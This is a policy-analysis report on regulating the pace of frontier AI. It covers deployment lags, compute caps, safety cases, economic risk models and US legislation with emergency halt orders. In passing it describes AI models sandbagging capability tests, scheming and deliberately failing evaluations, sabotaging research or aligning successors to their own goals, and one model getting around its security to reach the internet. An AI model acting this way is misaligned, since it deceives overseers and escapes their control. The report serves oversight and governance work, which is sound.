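The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" will be hard to apply because frontier companies now update their models so often. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, which is shorter than the proposed 60-day wait. If a company finished a model every 49 days and each one triggered that wait, it could never use its newest model for capability research.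 In each cycle, it would use the previous model for 38 days and the one before that for the other 11. With a 14-day wait, it could use its newest model for 35 days of each cycle.

A company might avoid most waiting periods by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a regulator requires a wait when a model gains at least 20% on some index of capability, and the company improves its model by 10% every three weeks. No single update triggers a wait, yet after five updates the model is about 60% more capable. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the best model that has already completed its wait. The second update would then trigger the rule, since two gains of 10% compound to 21%.

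Another way is to define the limit by capability from the start. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a "deployment lag" of a given number of months. In one version, a company may use only models at least that old for AI research. In the other, it may use any model no more capable than those it had trained that many months ago. Under the second version, it doesn't matter whether an update counts as a new model, but the rule requires a reliable measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

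Starting the waiting period at the end of training leaves another gap. A half-trained model may already be better than its predecessor, and a company could use it before the waiting period begins. A carefully written rule would also cover unfinished versions.

### How much time a wait buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which is generous because small updates could easily escape it. Lifland also assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same computer model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond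 human ability).

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they rely on the same model, so one does not independently confirm the other.

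The delays are short because research continues with a model that is only slightly less capable. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons gives a rough estimate of the gap. If the newest model can do tasks that take a human expert 27 hours, a model 14 days older can do tasks of about 25 hours. A model 60 days older can do tasks of about 18 hours, and one 90 days older about 15. Researchers would notice the loss, but they would still have a very capable assistant.

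The wait matters more as AI takes over more of the research. If progress speeds up, a model of a given age is further behind the newest ones, and each generation is late partly because the previous one was. This is why the later milestones in the table are delayed by more than the wait itself. The rule also has an unusual political advantage, which the AI Futures Project pointed out in August. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can easily accept a wait because they expect it to change little.

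Lifland finds that Anthropic's pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in the same model, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the company discovers in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a build-up of unused discoveries a "software overhang". It can cause a burst of progress once training resumes, which is also a worry about ending a long pause.

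Amodei considers six weeks a lot, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right in commercial terms. If so, Anthropic accepted a fairly large commercial setback for very little delay in dangerous capabilities, and the main benefit has to come from the security work.

### Longer lags and compute caps

The AI Futures Project would prefer a much longer wait, such as the nine-month lag it suggested in August. With that lag, by the same rough arithmetic, a company whose newest model could do 27-hour tasks would be doing its research with a model that could do tasks of about 5 hours. With a six-month lag, the figure would be about 8 or 9 hours.

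Besides slowing progress, a lag of this length might postpone the point at which AI can sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve its own ends. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them internally for research, giving outsiders months to discover problems. There is some evidence that such problems take time to appear. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic had introduced before wider internal use of its models as agents. The most concerning behaviour in Mythos Preview emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use. Fourteen days is much better than one, but some of the most important faults may appear only during long, complicated tasks.

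The project's main alternative is a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. A cap would move most of the research share to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

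A year is much more than the few months gained from a 60-day wait, but the comparison is uneven because a 15% cap is a far harsher restriction. In general, elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has most of its effect later, when AI is doing more of the work. They would use both if politics were no obstacle, and would otherwise push for whichever is more feasible.

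It is less clear whether the extra computing power for safety has to come from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a regulator minimises the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to any capability. When going at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to early safety research reduced the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that safety work can matter more than delay, but the model allows only limited delay. It also assumes that safety research reliably reduces the danger, which is disputed.

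Lifland calls this kind of pacing "unconditional", as opposed to rules that depend on a risk assessment. An unconditional rule avoids disputes over risk findings, but it applies equally to safe and dangerous models.

### Objections

Critics of the 14-day wait mostly say that it is too short. Häggström, a mathematician, supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total gain would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate a gain of 37 days, because their model assumes that research continues during the waits. They also note that a 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

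This objection is right about the figures. The best reply is that the period can grow. Amodei would let an agency lengthen it, and Lifland sees value in practising the method even at 14 days. But that power only helps if the agency uses it, quite possibly against the wishes of the companies it regulates. If the aim is a year or more, it would be safer to start with a long period and require a decision to shorten it.

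Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Anthropic had earlier argued against pausing alone, and Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. There are some signs that others might follow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how smart superintelligence can get. OpenAI had also delayed training in September, after a model got around its security and reached the internet, but neither the essay nor the delay commits the company to a waiting period.

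Verification is harder than it looks, because the ban concerns what a model is doing and not just whether it is running. Lifland's paper on compute disclosures lists what auditors would have to establish:

- No internal job is running a restricted model.
- The company is not getting research help from its own new model through the version it sells to the public.
- It is not using another company's new model in the same way.
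- Auditors can account for all of the company's computing power, including any that it might hide.

Exemptions add to the difficulty, because a model helping with safety research may also produce a better training method, and somebody has to decide whether that work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

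Two arrangements could help. Amodei wants all frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun doing so with METR. The AI Futures Project wants companies to log and classify every job on their chips and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. In the full online version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that the remaining error would be about 6% with extra auditing measures, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That is probably good enough for a cap of 15%, but it is less reassuring for a ban on using a particular model, since 6% of a large company's computing power could run many copies of it.

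The objection that a wait helps rivals is strongest for China. The AI Futures Project puts America's raw lead in capabilities at about 4 to 8 months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12. A rule that delays the most advanced AI by 3.5 to 5 months could erase much of that lead if China ignored it. However, Chinese companies make some of their progress by learning from American models, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants tighter export controls to restrain China.

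Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's lead in months matters less than its lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, but Parrack estimates that with equally capable models, the American company could still do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore give up some of its lead and win it back later. The argument assumes that export controls hold, and that the United States would notice in time that it was falling behind and be willing to speed up.

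Some critics suspect that large companies favour safety rules because the rules burden smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. The newsletter essay *OPEC for Tokens?* argues against a different measure, a 30-day government review of frontier models before release. It calls the review "a rounding error for a lab with a Washington office" but a barrier for a small lab.

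A waiting period on research use is less open to this criticism. It would not cover small companies far from the frontier, and it would not restrict sales. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), argues that laboratories have only a few months after release to earn good margins on a frontier model. The rule could still hurt a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. An established company can use its previous model for research during the wait, but a newcomer may not have an earlier model nearly as good. It could rent an older model from a competitor, if the competitor's terms allow that kind of research.

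## Requiring developers to show safety before they continue

Unlike a waiting period, a burden-shifting deadline depends on what the developer can show about its model. It needs a standard of proof, someone to judge the evidence, and a way to produce that evidence for a model that may be dangerous.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator may halt a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, development continues when the evidence puts the chance of danger at 30%. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 5%, the same evidence leads to a halt. The two rules give different results whenever the estimate is between 5% and 50%, and evidence about frontier models will often fall in that range.

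The level of proof required matters as much as who must provide it. If a developer had to show only that danger was less than 50% likely, shifting the burden of proof would change almost nothing.

Developers hold most of the information about their systems, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to continue its case against France over nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden when damage might be irreversible, because the party threatening the damage may have most of the relevant facts. AI developers likewise control the models, the training records and most of the test results. A dissent is not law, but the argument doesn't depend on its legal force. If developers can continue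 whenever the evidence is unclear, they have little reason to run tests that might resolve the uncertainty.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that before developing or deploying high-risk AI, developers show that its risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. Others, including the drafters of a California bill, had asked for something similar, but *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that nobody had specified what the evidence should look like. It recommends the safety case, a method that six British industries already use.

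### From claim to decision

Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among their uses. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, so most of the process is public.

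Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. It supported the first point with earlier research and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second by testing the model on tasks that stood in for the real abilities.

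Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, looking for ways the model might be unsafe. They first had to work out what the claim meant. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

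The reviewers then challenged the argument on the grounds that severe harm does not always require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This took only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. Their other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a coding error, but that is under half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to support their objection.

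The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and a scheming model might fail deliberately.

The last step should be a decision, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been purely research. Because the case had weak support and unanswered objections, a burden-shifting rule would have required a halt until Google DeepMind narrowed the claim or found better evidence. Such a halt might well have stopped a harmless model, since the reviewers found gaps in the argument but no sign of actual scheming.

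A favourable decision would also need an expiry date. This case relied on the AI lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes their products more useful.

### What a fixed date adds

A fixed deadline stops a developer from putting off its review by keeping the model in-house. Suppose a model reaches a review threshold on 1 March and the rule allows 90 days. Without a favourable finding by 30 May, the developer has to stop using the model internally and stop training its successors, even if the review is unfinished or inconclusive, or a test is disputed.

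The date also lets everyone plan for a possible halt. The company can arrange other work for its computers and avoid promising customers a release date, and governments can prepare to enforce it. Regulators could grant provisional permission in the meantime, much as they approve some drugs before the proof is complete, but that permission would also need a fixed end date.

A deadline can also encourage haste. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that time pressure reduces scrutiny, and that AI can now write documents that look coherent even when no human understands the subject. A company could therefore submit an impressive safety case just before the deadline that neither its executives nor the regulator understood.

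They suggest that whoever makes the decision should sign a statement explaining why their understanding is sufficient and what they do not understand. Somebody would then test whether the signer can explain the safety case, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The team has designed such tests but does not yet know whether they work in practice. The tests would also take time, which is scarce under a tight deadline.

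### When the reviewer is late

In the same example, suppose the developer submits its case on day 60 and the review takes three months, as the Gemini review did. The answer arrives on day 150, two months after the deadline.

If development must stop on day 90 even when the reviewer hasn't answered, the developer suffers for someone else's delay, and an understaffed or hostile reviewer can impose a halt by doing nothing. If development can continue until the answer arrives, the developer gains from delay and can cause it by answering questions slowly or sending more documents than anyone can read. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow by nearly half during a two-month delay.

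Separate deadlines for the developer and the reviewer would be fairer. The developer might have to submit a complete safety case by day 60, and the reviewer to answer by day 90. If the developer is late, development stops. If the reviewer is late, the developer may keep using its model as before, but may not train a stronger one or give the current one riskier work. Even this limited pause would be expensive for a frontier company, so the government would have to pay for enough reviewers.

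Reviewers can also save time. Barrett and colleagues found grounds for rejecting the Gemini case very early, and could have sent it back then and asked for the missing material if they had been in closer contact with the developer. Their review took about four person-months, which six people working full time could finish in roughly three weeks. But that covered only one round, with no revised case, and leading laboratories now release a frontier model about every 49 days. Reviewers who already work inside the company would have a much better chance of keeping up than a team that starts when the case arrives.

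### Coordinated Pausing, 2023

An early scheme put the burden on developers only after a pause had begun. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
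3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The threshold for resuming could be higher than the one for pausing, so the model would have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it had failed. Alaga and Schuett did not define either threshold, and they expected that whoever made the decision would need some discretion.

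Who decides when a developer can resume depends on which of four versions of the pause developers or governments adopt. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. Under a contract between developers, they decide together. In the third version, they all hire the same auditor, who decides for them. In the fourth, the law requires the pause and a regulator decides. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was a good balance between desirability and feasibility, and wanted legal requirements eventually. At the time, they knew of only one organisation that could do the auditor's job, ARC Evals, which later became METR.

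None of the steps has a time limit. A developer can delay the pause by running the tests slowly, and an auditor can prolong it by taking too long to judge the safety measures. In the voluntary version, developers choose how long to pause, under whatever public pressure exists. A deadline would help most at the first step, where a model that had not passed its tests by then would count as having failed.

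Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but people who agree on it can still disagree about whether a given model is dangerous enough to pause.

### The case for judging risk directly

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called a system of outside risk assessments its best guess at the ideal way to regulate frontier AI. Several independent assessors would have the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate how much risk the company would create over a coming period. The government would limit the weighted average of their estimates, for example to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

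This limit is extremely loose by ordinary standards. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 40% after 17 months. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposes such a high figure because it doubts that a country acting alone, with rivals close behind, could achieve a much lower one.

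The rule is attractive because it addresses the danger directly. Unlike a compute cap or a waiting period, it does not slow a company with a good safety case, and a company with a bad one has several ways to improve it. The company could choose a less efficient design that people can inspect more easily, pay for constant monitoring, or give a named employee the power to withdraw a model. If staff catch a model trying to align its successor with its own goals, they need to take that model out of use, because slowing research would not be enough.

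This requirement should also time delays better than a constant compute cap, which the project expects to add most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Assessors could let companies move quickly then and hold them back later, when the danger is greatest and the models are most useful for safety research. Companies would also have a strong commercial reason to pay for that research, because they could not continue without it. Amodei supports parts of this approach, and the November principles for legislation include risk assessments and audits.

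### Westover's critique

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November 2026, argues against relying on this method now. It considers a rule under which a company must make a convincing safety case before deploying a model, and must halt development if outside auditors find the case unconvincing. The project had already warned in August that the approach would need preparation and that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game, and Westover thinks a poor version is the likely outcome.

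Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. So far, developers have had the easier task of arguing that their models are not capable of such harm. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to make this argument, but also expected models to cross the dangerous thresholds eventually. A developer must then argue that a model which could cause a catastrophe will not do so. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini made the easier argument, and its reviewers still found the evidence weak.

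Westover expects assessors to approve dangerous development because they have no agreed method for judging safety. They would have to rely on personal judgement while companies and their supporters press for progress to continue. Dangerous development would then carry on with official approval. Vague standards would also let a regulator favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

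Stopping at the point of danger may also be too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before the company asks to deploy it. If a halt came at an unpredictable moment, governments would have little time to agree on an international one. Companies might also avoid releasing their models, or running the most informative tests on them, for fear of what this would reveal.

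Westover also has a lesser worry that the pause might last too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits. Both a long pause and the predicted easy approvals could result from a standard that nobody knows how to meet. The outcome would then depend more on politics than on evidence about the model, because strict assessors would keep development stopped indefinitely and those who could not accept that would approve cases that fell short.

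Westover would restrict capability research directly, for example with a six-month lag or a compute cap, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

### What advocates can answer

One answer is for developers to claim less, because smaller claims are much easier to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts that nobody can list all the hazards of an AI system in advance. A developer can instead argue that a model is safe for certain users and tasks, or that it adds little risk compared with an existing system, and update the argument as tests reveal new hazards. But if each model is compared only with the one before, small increases in risk add up. If each may be 5% riskier than its predecessor, the tenth successor could be about 63% riskier than the original. To prevent this, the regulator needs a fixed limit on total risk,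 which nobody can yet measure well.

Developers can also offer more than test results. Wasil and colleagues would include evidence about a model's internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes hopes that safety cases will eventually contain mathematical models and formal proofs. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. Safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

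The Gemini review shows that outsiders can find serious faults using little more than published documents. But no permission depended on the result, so nobody had much reason to pressure the reviewers to approve. If the default were to stop, an unsure reviewer could withhold approval more easily, but the company would also have more reason to apply pressure.

The cliff objection depends partly on how the rule is designed. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to judge the risk over the coming months, including what a company would do if its next training run produced a more capable model than expected. A good forecast would allow an earlier slowdown. However, assessors cannot reliably judge the risk of existing models, and forecasting the risk of a model that does not exist yet must be harder.

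To keep the pause from lasting too long, the project would let the government relax the limit if China sped up. How often the government would need to do this depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China. They disagree largely about how much a month of safety research reduces the risks.

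### How fast safety research has to work

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around that unknown. Gan's "development deadline" is a cap on delay, not a date for proving safety. Each milestone in AI progress may arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. The "risk ceiling" limits the danger at any moment. Gan asks when a regulator can promise to keep within both limits.

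The scenario begins with the first AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI, given that it has not happened yet:

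hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* × speed is the danger of moving to stronger ones, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves the hazard. Going more slowly reduces the monthly danger from moving to stronger models, but the company spends more months exposed to the danger of running the current one. Extra time therefore helps mainly if the company uses it to learn something useful.

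Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling for three companies together is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or a chance of just under 5%. The hazard therefore has to fall 57-fold, which requires safety knowledge, *S*, to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. This is equivalent to halving the hazard 5.8 times.

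A company that put all its computing power into safety research could add at most 0.236 to *S* each month, if research were as productive as Gan's fitted value. It would need 4.05 ÷ 0.236, or about 17.2 months. The cap on delay allows 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the extra 12. But nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it is less productive, the minimum time rises in proportion:

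| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Minimum time to reach the ceiling | Possible within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes, on this test |
| 0.75 | 23 months | Yes, on this test |
| 0.57 | 30 months | Barely |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |

If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no schedule can satisfy both promises. Above that level, success is still not certain, because the calculation sets aside no computing power for developing the final model.

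### Learning first, then replaying development

In Gan's solution, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, without advancing its models' capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The replay takes a small share of the company's computing power because that power doubles every six months in the scenario, and so quadruples during the year of learning. Capability research at full speed would have taken half of the company's computing power. A year later, the same amount is an eighth of the total, which leaves seven-eighths for safety.

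Both promises hold under this schedule if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a schedule that works nor rule one out. At 0.69, learning first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe over the whole period. The chance at full speed is 75% even with the higher, fitted productivity, so comparing the two probably understates the benefit of learning first.

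Customers lose an average of 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The model assumes that the company's computing power grows during this period, though a real company would struggle to keep buying chips for that long without sales.

Better evidence about productivity would reduce the five-year loss. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose 7.5 months of learning and let the company serve customers during the replay, which would bring the loss to 4.1%. If productivity were exactly the fitted value, the risk would again be about 8%.

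### Which numbers are judgments

These results depend on guessed inputs. Gan took several from the AI Futures Project's worked example: the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under a regime of safety cases, the three companies and the year of permissible delay. Gan chose others for illustration, such as the growth of computing power and how the company divides it.

The model's figure for research productivity is fitted to these guesses. Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be for that pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This requires a month of research at the usual level of effort to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because Gan assumes the reduction in risk when fitting the model, the results cannot confirm that safety cases would reduce risk this much.

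Many people would dispute the 75%, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. The assumption that early lessons keep their full value for later models matters more. If half of those lessons no longer apply as capabilities rise, learning first succeeds only when research is more productive than the fitted value.

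A developer can also pass every monthly check and still run a high total risk, so a regulator who wants to limit the total has to cap it directly. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The schedule that learns first has a much lower total risk because its hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan's arithmetic means that setting a date by which developers must show safety cannot guarantee that they will. If a regulator sets the date 30 months ahead and research turns out to be half as productive as the fitted value, no company could meet the standard in time. A default-to-pause rule would hold the standard and let the delay grow, whereas a compute cap would fix the delay in advance and let the risk turn out higher. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development to stay under the risk ceiling causes 25 months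 of delay at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter, compared with the 12 months the regulator had planned for. A government that could not accept such a delay would have to relax the standard, and the company would then go ahead with a model it had not shown to be safe.

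## Deadlines in US frontier AI bills and the White House Accord

A developer can amend its own safety policy the day before a deadline, but it cannot amend a statute. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would set deadlines for frontier developers, and two of them would let the government halt a model. Most of the deadlines are for documents, however, and under the main House bill a halt would expire unless it is renewed. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that sets much earlier deadlines but no penalty for missing them.

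### The main House bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, after which states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted again.

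Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September.

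The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers' duties increase with their size. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

| Developer | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments | Before release or at the same time |
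| Any frontier developer | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor to check compliance | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Large | Register with the Commerce Department | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Large | Summarise the risks from internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
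| Very large | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | One year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on the work |

A company that grows into a higher category later would have at least 90 days to comply with that category's one-year duties.

None of these duties requires the government to approve a model. A developer could publish a report that describes an unsolved risk and release the model the same day. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for publishing no report or for knowingly misleading readers, but not for releasing the model despite the risk.

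The registration rule comes closest to a default-to-pause rule. Without a current registration, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model". However, to register, it only has to pay a fee and supply its names, addresses, main owners and contact details. The specific fine for operating without a registration is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the $1 billion that a large developer has spent on AI. Congress could make this a real deadline that puts the burden of proof on developers by also requiring them to have a favourable safety assessment on file.

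### When outside verification would begin

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, and the one-year period for hiring a verifier cannot begin until that licence is granted. A slow or unwilling official could therefore postpone the duty to hire one indefinitely.

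The wait would be long even if everyone met their deadlines. Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the licensing rules were ready on 30 June. If the first licence followed three months later, very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire a verifier. The verifier would have to report at least every six months, so the first report might not arrive until March 2029. Some of this delay is justified, because companies cannot hire a licensed verifier until one has been licensed. But Congress could require a temporary alternative, such as an unlicensed auditor, after a fixed date.

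The verifier would judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because it sets no upper limit on the risk. A company that expected its model to cure major diseases could argue for accepting a high risk.

If the verifier finds a weakness and recommends corrections, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. The bill leaves the rules on when corrections are compulsory to later regulations. Until then, a company could apparently receive an unfavourable opinion and carry on. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

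The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Office of Rep. Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill gives no separate start date for this restriction, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, a year before the federal requirement for a safety framework. The restriction has no end date, whereas the broader ban in the June draft would have ended after three years.

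### Emergency orders that expire

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
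3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

The government bears the consequences of missing these time limits. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March. The decision is due by 10 April and the provisional order lapses on 15 April, which may leave five days to complete a final order. If the Secretary has not issued a final order before the provisional one lapses, the developer can resume. The government would also lose its power to stop that activity on the same evidence, because a final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force, and the Secretary cannot issue another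 provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

To keep a model halted for a full year, the Secretary would have to make at least five decisions: a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. If the Secretary failed to make any one of them, the company could continue.

Violating an order carries fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it with a small update, as it might escape a waiting period. Going to court does not lift an order. Apart from constitutional challenges, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, and they could overturn a final order only on limited grounds,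 such as that it was arbitrary. The expiry dates are thus one of the developer's main protections against a mistaken or politically motivated halt.

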